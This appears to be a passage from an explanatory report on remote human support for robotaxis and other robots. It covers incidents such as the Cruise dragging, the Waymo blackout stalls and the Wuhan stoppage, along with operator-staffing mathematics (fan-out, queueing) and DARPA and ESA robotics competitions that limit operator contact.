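More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day, but in most of those meetings staff played a video over faulty internet connections and did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and misjudgement, and found no proof of an intent to mislead. Its evidence came mainly from Cruise's own staff and documents, since it did not interview the regulators. Cruise recalled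 950 vehicles that November.

### The Santa Monica collision of January 2026

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact. It stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

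A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived. A person assessed the scene and called for help before the car moved, which is close to the order Koopman recommends after the Cruise crash.

The two cases differ in difficulty as well as procedure. The child was on her feet and away from the car, so the agent's task was much easier than it would have been with someone trapped. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or published how long the car was stopped in the lane.

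It is also unclear whether the Cruise car would have waited if nobody had answered. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter less than a month later that a collision alert should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, but that its cars are designed to pull over with or without the operator's confirmation. This avoids leaving a car in traffic when the link is down, but it is safe only if the car can reliably rule out a person underneath, which Cruise's car could not do.

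### When a whole fleet stops

Companies often have their cars stop when the connection is lost. Nuro's cars come to a safe state if they lose all connectivity. Motional's do so if the link is lost during a support session, partly as a precaution and partly so the company can keep track of its fleet. Waymo's can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Waymo and Zoox run several remote centres, so another can take over if one fails.

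Each of these choices is reasonable for a single car, but a network failure can trigger them in every car at once. The stopped cars then block one another, other traffic and the staff on their way to help. In August 2023, a line of Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and the company blamed an overloaded mobile network. In December 2025, a power cut in the same city stalled Waymo cars.

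Robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and said that nobody was injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Some reportedly stayed inside for nearly two hours.

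The stoppage is confirmed, but its cause is not. A commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform made the cars stop where they were, and that several following vehicles ran into them. This explanation fits the account of a passenger who pressed the SOS button after ten minutes in a stationary car and was told that a network fault was to blame, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 김's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) notes that the emergency call function reportedly failed in other cars. By early September, Baidu's cars had returned to some outlying districts of the city, but the company had still not disclosed the cause.

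Simultaneous stops are hard to clear because companies staff for average demand. Suppose a company has 20 recovery crews and each needs 30 minutes per car, including travel. If 100 stops are spread evenly over a day, about two crews are busy at any time. If all 100 happen at once, the crews need two and a half hours to clear them, even if traffic doesn't delay them.

Better onboard fallbacks would reduce the problem. A car that can drive without its link could finish the trip or leave the main road before parking, and stop at once only if it also meets an exception. 凤凰网 reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, requires the driving system to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance by itself. The standard would not prevent a stoppage caused by a fault in the driving software that every car shares. To prevent that, a company needs to release updates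 to a few cars first and keep a simpler backup system that does not contain the same fault.

### Who moves a stopped robot

If a stopped robot's software cannot recover, an operator may be able to move the robot a short distance remotely, as with Tesla's and Waymo's low-speed tools. These tools need a working link, so they are useless in many of the cases that leave a robot stranded. If remote control fails, someone has to go to the robot.

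Field staff can restart a car, drive it by hand or arrange a tow. Cruise's first team reached the San Francisco crash within 10 to 15 minutes, though a company with fewer staff nearby would take longer. Two people can lift many pavement robots and legged robots. One person may be able to carry a drone that has landed away from home, but someone has to find it first, so its last reported position matters. In a mine or a collapsed building, recovery may be too dangerous for people, and the owner may have to abandon the robot.

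A robot that regains its link or clears a fault may start to move while someone is touching it. Staff therefore need a reliable way to disable its motors and a clear sign that the motors are disabled.

### What California and Texas require

Emergency crews may need a robotaxi to stay where it is, as the rescuers in San Francisco did with the Cruise car, or to move, as when it stalls in front of a fire engine. They have to be able to reach someone who can hold the car in place or move it.

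Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has required companies that run cars with no driver on board to keep a telephone line for emergency officials. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that officials beside it can speak to a remote operator. Officials can send the company an "emergency geofencing" message that marks out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026 give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency officials' calls.

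Texas now requires licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Under the state's Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, the plan must explain how crews can contact a support specialist who is available whenever the vehicles operate, how to tell whether automated driving is engaged, and how to remove and tow a vehicle safely. Texas relies on the plan to prepare crews, whereas California also sets deadlines for the company's response.

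The deadlines should help most when one car is in the way and its connection works. In a stoppage like Wuhan's, dozens of crews and passengers could call at once, and a company can only meet a 30-second limit if it has enough people to answer. A geofencing message goes to the company, which cannot pass it on to a car that has lost its connection. That car must recognise the fire engine and get out of its way by itself, or someone at the scene must move it.

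## How many robots one operator can support

The number of operators a company needs depends on how long each robot can work alone and how long a person takes to help it. Researchers use these two times to calculate the maximum number of robots one operator can support. The workable number is lower, sometimes much lower.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the person must then spend to bring the robot back to peak performance.

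Suppose a delivery robot can work alone for 28 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. While it works alone, the operator can give 14 other robots two minutes each and get back to it just in time. The operator can therefore support 15 robots. In general:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that the operator has just left. Fan-out would rise to 29 if the neglect time doubled to 56 minutes or if the interaction time halved to one minute, so improving the operator's screen can raise fan-out as much as improving the robot.

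Fan-out depends on the chosen threshold. A company that tolerates late meals can leave its robots alone for longer and report a higher fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Fan-out then rises even though the robots may get less done.

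In a mixed fleet, the robot that needs help most often can limit how many robots one operator can support. Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve the rest of the team. Suppose one delivery robot has a faulty sensor and can work alone for only five minutes. An operator who serves every robot in strict rotation could support just two others, because helping three would take six minutes. But an operator who returned to the faulty robot every seven minutes, and helped two of the others between visits, could support eight others.

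The order in which the operator attends to robots therefore matters as well as the average times. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulation, and finds that better scheduling can increase the number of robots one person can manage and that the maximum is never below the fan-out estimate. In experiments, however, people have tended to manage fewer robots than the fan-out estimate.

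### Why people manage fewer robots than the formula predicts

If each robot needs two minutes of help in every 30, one operator can support 15 robots without delay only if they need help one at a time, and the operator is then busy every second. If the robots need help at random times instead, there is a 26% chance at any moment that at least two need it and a 36% chance that none does. The operator can't save the idle time for later, so some robots have to wait.

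Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits two minutes on average, fan-out falls from 15 to 8. Waiting time includes the time a robot queues while the operator helps another, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. The time an operator takes to decide what to do already counts as interaction time.

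Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft. Each supervised four simulated drones on a strike mission, with one of four levels of software support. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the support. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the delay when the workload was light and 72% when it was heavy.

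One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes to relieve them. This backfired because people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

Robotaxis request help, so their operators should lose less time to unnoticed problems, but the operators still have to take in an unfamiliar scene. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help, recalling its situation, solving the problem and entering the command. They expect interaction time to rise with the number of robots because the first two parts take longer. If switching adds 30 seconds to each two-minute interaction in the example, fan-out falls from 15 to 12.

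Olsen and Wood also measured fan-out directly. They gave people 18 simulated robots to search a maze for targets and counted how many were active on average. Early participants often collected their fee without trying hard, so the researchers held races in groups of eight, with cash prizes. The results varied with the robot, the maze and the screen:

| Simulated robot | Dense obstacles | Sparser obstacles | Dense obstacles, smaller screen |
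|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The same planning robot had a fan-out of nine in one maze and five in another, so a company can't assume that a figure from a quiet suburb will hold in a crowded city centre. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robot, its fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. These simulated robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

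Trust matters because operators often step in before they need to. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by timing how long a robot ran before it got stuck. This gave results that were too high, partly because people redirected robots that were heading for dead ends, and gave them short, easy goals when they doubted the robots' abilities. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long the robot can work alone and how long the operator thinks it can. Its study found that the two most common models both overestimate fan-out. If the operator in the example checks each robot after 13 minutes, although it could manage 28, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 7.5 instead of 15. Better software would recover that capacity only if the operator came to trust it.

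Greater robot ability does help when people use it. *Plan or not* (2014) put fan-out in a remote search-and-rescue task at 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, which means the robot took up about 43% and 60% of the operator's time, respectively.

An operator also needs some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, that limit would allow ten robots, before accounting for waiting time. In the *MOSAIC* quarry trial, the operator was busy for 78% of the mission with four robots, although an autonomy ratio of 86% would imply a fan-out of seven.

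### A pool of operators as a queue

Robotaxi companies generally pool their operators instead of assigning each one a fixed set of cars. At Waymo, for example, any suitably certified agent can take the next request. The pool works as a queue, and its behaviour depends on how fast requests arrive compared with how fast agents can answer them.

Sharing a queue among operators greatly reduces waiting. Suppose requests arrive at random and take 30 seconds on average to handle, with the wide variation that standard queueing models assume. If an operator has a separate queue and is busy 70% of the time, requests wait 70 seconds on average. In a shared pool of 70 operators who are equally busy, fewer than one request in 100 has to wait at all. Even if the pool is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is only about five seconds, compared with nine and a half minutes for the separate operator. The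 disadvantage is that an operator in a pool has usually never seen the car before.

When requests keep arriving faster than a pool of agents can handle them, waits get longer. For example, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request can handle 140 requests a minute. If 210 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 70 a minute. After half an hour, 2,100 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes.

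Delays continue after the surge ends. If arrivals then drop to 70 a minute, the agents need another half-hour to clear the backlog. Keeping up with the surge from the start would have required 35 more agents, who would have had little to do the rest of the time.

Some spare capacity is useful even without a surge. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo used an experiment and a simulation to study several operators supervising robots together. Their simulation suggests that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. A company that cuts its staff until everyone is always busy may therefore get less work from its robots.

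### What Waymo's numbers imply

Waymo keeps its operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential but has published figures that allow some estimates. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and weekly totals of over 4 million miles and 400,000 rides.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 agent-hours a week, so the fleet drove roughly 340 miles per agent-hour. If each agent works 40 hours a week, keeping 70 on duty requires employing 294 people, before allowing for holidays or training.

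Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives 43 per agent, but many of those vehicles are charging, being cleaned or parked. The fleet's four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 mph while driving, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 mph the figure is 17. These are weekly averages, so there may be many more moving cars per agent at rush hour and fewer before dawn.

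Neither 43 nor 23 is a fan-out, because neither measures how busy the agents are. The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on a single collision.

Waymo keeps its intervention rate secret, but these figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Dividing the agent-hours by the number of rides gives about 106 seconds per ride. Agents could have spent that long on an average ride, including the empty driving around it, only if they never paused between requests. If they were busy 70% of the time, they spent about 74 seconds per ride. At 15 mph, an average ride accounts for about 40 minutes of driving, so agents were involved for at most about 4% of it.

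These figures are already out of date. Waymo's fleet is put at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The number of agents need not have grown in proportion, since Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that better software has materially reduced requests per mile. Expansion has the opposite effect. By August, Waymo was in 15 US cities and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

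### Ratios in China and at delivery firms

The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it aimed to have one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. That is fewer vehicles per assistant than Waymo's 43, but the two figures are comparable only if Pony.ai also counts every vehicle it owns and only the assistants on duty. If it counts only moving vehicles, its target is more ambitious than Waymo's estimated 23.

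Delivery robots have needed far more attention. In 2019, Kiwibot's operators in Colombia reportedly each handled up to three delivery robots in Berkeley, California, and sent each robot new directions every five to ten seconds. If an instruction took three or four seconds, the fan-out formula would also give about three. Kiwibot's operators were choosing the route almost continuously, while Waymo's agents answer occasional questions, so the ratios are for different jobs. Delivery robots have become much more capable since then.

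### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across the city. Congestion became so bad that police directed traffic at junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may occasionally ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger one, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. The spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

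*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some accounts report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but a single car can stop more than once.

Waymo's agents could not get every car moving. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) cites a company spokesperson who said that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks manually retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders moved cars in two cases. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals in all. It also found that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

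The telephone line for emergency crews was also overloaded, and one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold. The people best able to identify which cars were in the way therefore could not reach anyone who might move them.

Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The disruption lasted overnight and into the next day.

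At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had given its cars more information about power cuts, revised its emergency procedures, improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline dispatchers further and set up a triage system for urgent problems. It can also now send an instruction to the whole fleet during a regional power cut, so cars do not need to contact an agent at each dark signal.

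Waymo would not say how many staff it had added for surges, how many operators it had per vehicle, or how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines. The company replied that their location had made no difference, which is plausible because latency has little effect on advice. The number of agents and the number of questions the cars were sending them mattered more.

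### When many robots ask for the same reason

Fan-out estimates usually assume that robots are independent. Crandall and colleagues define independence partly as one robot's performance not depending on another's. Simple queueing models also assume that one request does not make another more likely. Neither assumption held during the blackout, because a single fire led hundreds of cars to request help with the same problem, and the stopped cars then got in each other's way.

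A shared cause of help requests is easy to miss in ordinary staffing data. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. If the cars are independent, they make an average of ten requests a minute, and more than 20 in a minute only about once every ten hours. A company with enough agents to answer 20 a minute would seem well prepared. If one event a year also makes half the fleet ask for help at once, it adds 500 requests to a yearly total of more than 5 million, which raises the average by only about 0.01%. But the agents would need 25 minutes to answer those 500 requests, even if no others arrived.

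Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, according to its letter. Those factors should predict demand well during the Friday evening rush, but they cannot predict a substation fire. A company also needs to list the events that could affect many cars at once, such as power cuts, floods, network failures and bad software updates, and estimate how many requests each would cause. The shared pool helps if the trouble is in one city, because agents who usually help cars elsewhere can respond, but a blackout in San Francisco could then delay answers to cars in Phoenix.

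When requests exceed capacity, the order in which agents answer them becomes critical. A car in front of a fire station should come before one at a quiet kerb, even if it asked later. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests at Waymo could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. He bases this on a problem he has observed in the wider industry. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately could direct an agent to a car that cannot move until another one does.

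A company can also reduce the number of robots on the road, as Zoox is prepared to do. This works best early, because a car that is already stuck in traffic still needs help after the company stops accepting new rides.

The cars could also request help less often. Confirmation checks take up agents' time even when the car was right, just as false alarms do. A request takes a few seconds when agents are free but 15 minutes in the backlog example, so a car should need a stronger reason to send one when the queue is long. During a backlog, a car at a dark traffic signal should go ahead if it estimates that it can almost certainly cross safely. If it cannot determine whether a police officer is waving it through, it should still request help and find somewhere safe to wait.

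Waymo's fleet-wide instruction saves the most operator time, because it answers the same question for every car at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) argues more generally that giving one command to many robots spreads the interaction time among them and raises fan-out. If a two-minute instruction covers ten robots, each takes 12 seconds of the operator's time.

Group commands let one person manage more robots, but make each robot harder to observe and direct. Perkins (2025) measured this drawback over three experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*. At a dark junction, a general instruction to proceed can't account for a fire hose across one street. A mistaken instruction can also affect every car that receives it, so each car still has to check the junction itself and be able to ask for help.

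## Competitions that restrict contact with the operator

The San Francisco blackout accidentally tested how robots manage when operators cannot attend to them. Competition organisers test this deliberately by removing the operator, allowing only one, or delaying and interrupting the data link. They then score how well the robots do their task. They do not need to define autonomy, because a robot that depends on people loses time or points. The best-known of these competitions are run by DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

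### Racing without an operator

In March 2004, DARPA's first Grand Challenge sent driverless vehicles on a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. Teams received the route as a list of GPS points two hours before the start. Once a vehicle had set off, its team could not see its sensor data or send it anything. Officials in a car behind it could pause, restart or permanently shut down the vehicle by radio. The vehicle that went farthest covered just over seven miles.

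Five of 23 vehicles completed a similar 132-mile course in October 2005. Stanford University's Stanley won the prize with the fastest time, 6 hours 54 minutes, and finished 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm. Carnegie Mellon's other vehicle, H1ghlander, had led the race until its engine lost power.

People still influenced these runs. Carnegie Mellon's staff edited their vehicles' planned paths and speeds by hand in the two hours before the start. During the race, officials paused H1ghlander to let Stanley pass, which avoided a difficult overtaking manoeuvre. Neither counted against a vehicle, because the rules restricted only what a team could do after the start.

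The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. Eleven cars drove about 60 miles around a disused air base in California, among human drivers and each other, and had to obey the state's traffic laws. Each team received a road map in advance and the list of places to visit a few minutes before its car set off. Officials again had only the pause, release and shutdown controls. After the cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, officials stopped and separated them, then let both continue. Six cars finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won by about 20 minutes.

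A contest without operators tests whether a robot can finish alone, but it gives no credit for recognising when to ask for help. A car that stopped and sent a clear help request would have done no better than one that only stopped. Robotaxis need to recognise when to ask for help, so the 2007 results are weak evidence of how well such a car would work with an operator.

### A thin link to a disaster robot

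DARPA allowed human operators again in its Robotics Challenge but restricted their communication link to the robots. The contest followed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where workers could not vent hydrogen without excessive exposure to radiation, according to AP's *Disaster-response robot nets SKorean team $2m prize*. At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to do eight tasks: drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or clear debris, and climb stairs.

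The operators could not see the robot directly. One link was always available but carried only 9,600 bits per second, so a 100-kilobyte picture would take 83 seconds to arrive. A much faster link sent camera and LiDAR data to the operators, but DARPA cut it for up to 30 seconds at a time while the robot worked indoors.

Because of these cuts, robots that relied more on their operators lost more time. Suppose an operator waits an average of 15 seconds for a fresh view. If the operator must check the robot's position after each of 100 small movements, waiting takes up 25 of the 60 minutes. A robot that can turn a valve on a single command might need only ten checks and lose two and a half minutes. According to ExecutiveGov, Gill Pratt, who managed the contest, also saw autonomy as a way to help operators monitor a robot working without a continuous link.

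Each task was worth one point, and the faster time broke ties. Only the better of a team's two runs counted. If people had to recover the robot, for example after a fall, the team lost ten minutes. The Star's *South Koreans triumph in US robot challenge* (2015) reports that Team KAIST won with its robot DRC-Hubo, ahead of IHMC Robotics and Tartan Rescue. All three completed every task, in about 44, 50 and 55 minutes respectively, so a single recovery would have put KAIST behind IHMC.

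Mechanical design had a large effect on these results. DRC-Hubo could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it far less likely to fall than a robot that had to walk everywhere. Tartan Rescue's CHIMP had tracks on its limbs and got up by itself after a fall. Christopher Atkeson and colleagues compared several teams' experiences and concluded that once a robot's balance was good enough, operator errors became the main threat to its performance. A poor score could therefore result from a confusing screen rather than weak autonomy.

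### One supervisor underground

The Subterranean Challenge allowed each team only one operator. Teams of robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and dummies representing survivors. A team earned a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. Up to five people could prepare the robots at the entrance, but only the "human supervisor" could communicate with the robots once they had entered. The rule was meant to minimise human intervention and push teams towards autonomy, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

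What the supervisor could see or send depended on each team's software and radios, because DARPA did not prescribe it. In the earlier rounds, according to *CERBERUS* (2022), the winning team's supervisor saw a map from above, compressed camera images and each robot's status. The supervisor could override a robot's behaviour with a high-level command, request particular sensor data, and approve or discard objects the robots had detected. All of this required a radio link, which robots often lose underground.

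One 60-minute run decided the final in September 2021. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, an Australian team, each found 23 of the 40 objects, and CERBERUS won because it reached that score sooner. Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third with 18, one ahead of Team Explorer.

### Team MARBLE's hour

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) includes a timeline of every instruction MARBLE's supervisor gave in that run. The team used two legged Spot robots and two wheeled Huskies. It could have deployed more, but chose four so that one person could keep track of them. The supervisor's screen showed the combined map, each robot's position, goal and planned path, and a picture of most reported objects. The supervisor could set a destination for a robot or drive it with a joystick.

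| Supervisor's input | Times used | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a robot in at the start | 4 | 163 seconds within the hour |
| Remote driving later in the run | 5 | 1,083 seconds |
| Setting a destination | 0 | |
| Order to drop a radio beacon | 2 | Both to one Husky |
| Order to return home | 3 | All to one Spot, while driving it through fog |
| Object reports sent to DARPA | 34 | 18 scored |

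The first Spot entered as the clock started, and the second followed less than two minutes later. Three minutes into the run, the supervisor took control of the first Spot and spent four minutes driving it through a narrow cave passage. The Huskies went in after that, possibly because one person could not drive the Spot and launch them at the same time.

The longest intervention began at about 22 minutes. The second Spot had reached a foggy tunnel that its planner could not handle, so the supervisor drove it for almost ten minutes using live video. The robot then resumed exploring autonomously on the far side. MARBLE had not planned to send live video, but its flexible network let the team add it with a simple configuration change.

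The other three interventions gained no points. In two of them, lasting 24 and 21 seconds, the supervisor turned Huskies back from the exit as a precaution. In the third, the supervisor spent more than three minutes trying to drive the first Spot down some stairs, but failed because the link kept dropping. During that attempt, the second Spot slipped on a wet rock and fell. One Husky had already stopped with a hardware fault, so MARBLE lost half of its robots in the first 40 minutes.

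According to the timeline, the robots spent a combined 176 minutes or so in the course before failing or running out of time. The supervisor drove them for about 20 of those minutes, so they worked without remote driving for 89% of their time. But the supervisor spent about 21 minutes driving, or 35% of the hour, and used the rest to monitor, review reports and, in the last five minutes, search stored pictures for objects the robots had missed.

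A small share of the robots' time had a large effect on the score. Biggie and colleagues attribute eight points to the drives through the cave passage and the fog. In their text, the fog accounts for six and the cave for two, but their table reverses these figures. The supervisor also spotted five scored objects in the video that the detection software had missed. Some of those may already be counted in the eight points, so between 8 and 13 of the 18 points depended directly on human help. Without the fog drive, MARBLE would have finished below third place.

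The human supervisor also limited the team's performance. The robots passed near six objects that nobody reported, and Biggie and colleagues say the supervisor missed some of them because of excess workload. Of the 34 reports, 11 had the wrong position and five were false alarms. The software filtered out many false detections before the supervisor saw them. Without that filter, reviewing reports would have left the supervisor less time for driving through fog.

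### A simulated delay to the Moon

The European Space Agency (ESA) restricted contact in its Space Resources Challenge by imitating the communication delay between Earth and the Moon. Operators worked from a control room and could not see the terrain directly. The challenge simulated prospecting on the Moon, and robots had to detect boulders and patches of rare-earth oxides, as Oberacker and colleagues describe. ESA held the first round in the Netherlands in 2021 and the final in Luxembourg in 2022. Judges assessed the teams' maps and the resources they identified.

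A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator sees the result of a command at least 2.6 seconds after sending it. In that time, a rover travelling at 0.5 metres per second covers 1.3 metres. This delay makes continuous steering impractical, but an operator can still set a new waypoint every minute throughout the mission. The contest was therefore more a test of carrying out short instructions reliably than of working for long periods without instructions.

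A communication delay has an advantage over a patchy link as a way to measure autonomy, because a team cannot shorten it with better radios. In the Subterranean Challenge, MARBLE's Huskies carried beacons to extend the network, and the robots kept contact with the base station in most of the areas they explored. A rescue team would want this too, but it also gave the supervisor more chances to intervene, so better radios could raise a team's score without making its robots more autonomous.

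A joint entry from ETH Zurich and the German research institute FZI won ESA's contest with a team of robots that included legged ones. Researchers from both institutions later ran the *MOSAIC* quarry trial. Oberacker and colleagues note that operators in missions with scientific tasks have usually studied the data as it arrived and chosen waypoints, targets and measurements during the run. They add that this gets harder as the team of robots grows.

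### Robots and medics in the Triage Challenge

In DARPA's latest contest, the Triage Challenge, drones and ground robots search for actors and manikins with simulated injuries and assess who needs treatment first. The robots may not touch a casualty or clear rubble. They send their observations to the team's base station, which passes triage reports to DARPA for automatic scoring.

DARPA held one event a year from 2024 to 2026 and made the scenarios harder each time, according to its *Three Years, Three Events*. At the second event, teams had to operate with full autonomy and locate casualties accurately. DARPA added darkness, walking casualties and rough ground to the courses.

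DARPA (2026) divided the November 2026 final into tests called gates. In the first, each team had 15 minutes to find casualties with up to five robots and five staff. To qualify for a prize, a team had to find at least 60% of the casualties and have its robots navigate autonomously at least 60% of the time. Three further gates tested rapid triage, detailed assessment of injuries, and measurement of pulse and breathing. A person could carry the sensors or drive the robot in these three gates, unless the team wanted to reach the last stage.

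In that last stage, up to four teams worked with medics. Drones went in first, followed by ground robots and medics, who used the team's screen to find and treat casualties. A team could have ten robots and six staff. To qualify, it had to show full autonomy for at least 60% of each run through the first three gates. DARPA's website gives a stricter condition, which is passing all four gates "at full autonomy". Locating casualties and rapidly triaging them by machine each counted for 25% of the score, treating severely injured people before they "expired" for 20%, and two measures of evacuation for 15% each. Teams could also earn a bonus for autonomous operation.

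This score reflects what a rescue service wants better than a count of objects does, because a correct report is of little use if the medic cannot find the casualty. But the score also makes it harder to judge the robots themselves, because a quick medic can make up for a slow drone, and a clear screen can help more than a better planner.

A team's result against the 60% threshold depends on how time is counted. In MARBLE's 2021 run, the robots spent 89% of their working time without remote driving. The score drops to 65% if the whole team counts as non-autonomous whenever any robot is driven remotely. The second method penalises large teams, because remote driving of one robot counts against all the others.

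RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the DARPA Triage Challenge final and $1.5 million with custom-built drones and three Spot robots (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). The deciding scenario was a tornado that hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some in cars, collapsed buildings and basements. RoboScout had come third in 2024 and second in 2025. According to the University of Maryland, it also received an award in 2025 for finding the most casualties, so a different scoring rule could have put it first that year.

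### How much a ranking reveals

Scores in these contests vary greatly between runs. DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage* gives the results of both courses in 2025, a crashed aircraft and a night ambush:

| Team | Aircraft crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 (1st) | 192 (4th) | 728 (1st) |
| RoboScout | 383 (2nd) | 247 (3rd) | 630 (2nd) |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 (4th) | 279 (1st) | 546 (3rd) |
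| PRONTO | 321 (3rd) | 162 (6th) | 483 (4th) |
| UAS-DTU | 109 (6th) | 278 (2nd) | 387 (5th) |

DART won easily overall but came fourth at night, while UAS-DTU came second at night and sixth at the crash. All the teams had to be fully autonomous, so differences in human control should explain little of this, and sensors that work in the dark may explain more. In 2024, Engineering Dynamics scored 62 in one run, the highest of any team, and zero in its other two.

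A different team won each event of the Subterranean Challenge. *CMU, OSU team wins first event in DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Spice, 2019) reports that Team Explorer won the first, held in mines. *Team CoSTAR wins Urban Circuit of DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (The Robot Report, 2020) reports that Team CoSTAR won the second, held in an unfinished nuclear power plant, with 16 points. CERBERUS won the final. The teams improved at different rates and the surroundings changed, so the different winners do not prove that the results were random, but chance alone could produce large differences in score. If two equally good teams each had a 45% chance of finding each of 40 objects, independently, their scores would differ by five or more about three times in ten. Five points separated first and third place in the final. Real scores probably vary more, because a robot that falls early misses every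 object in its part of the course.

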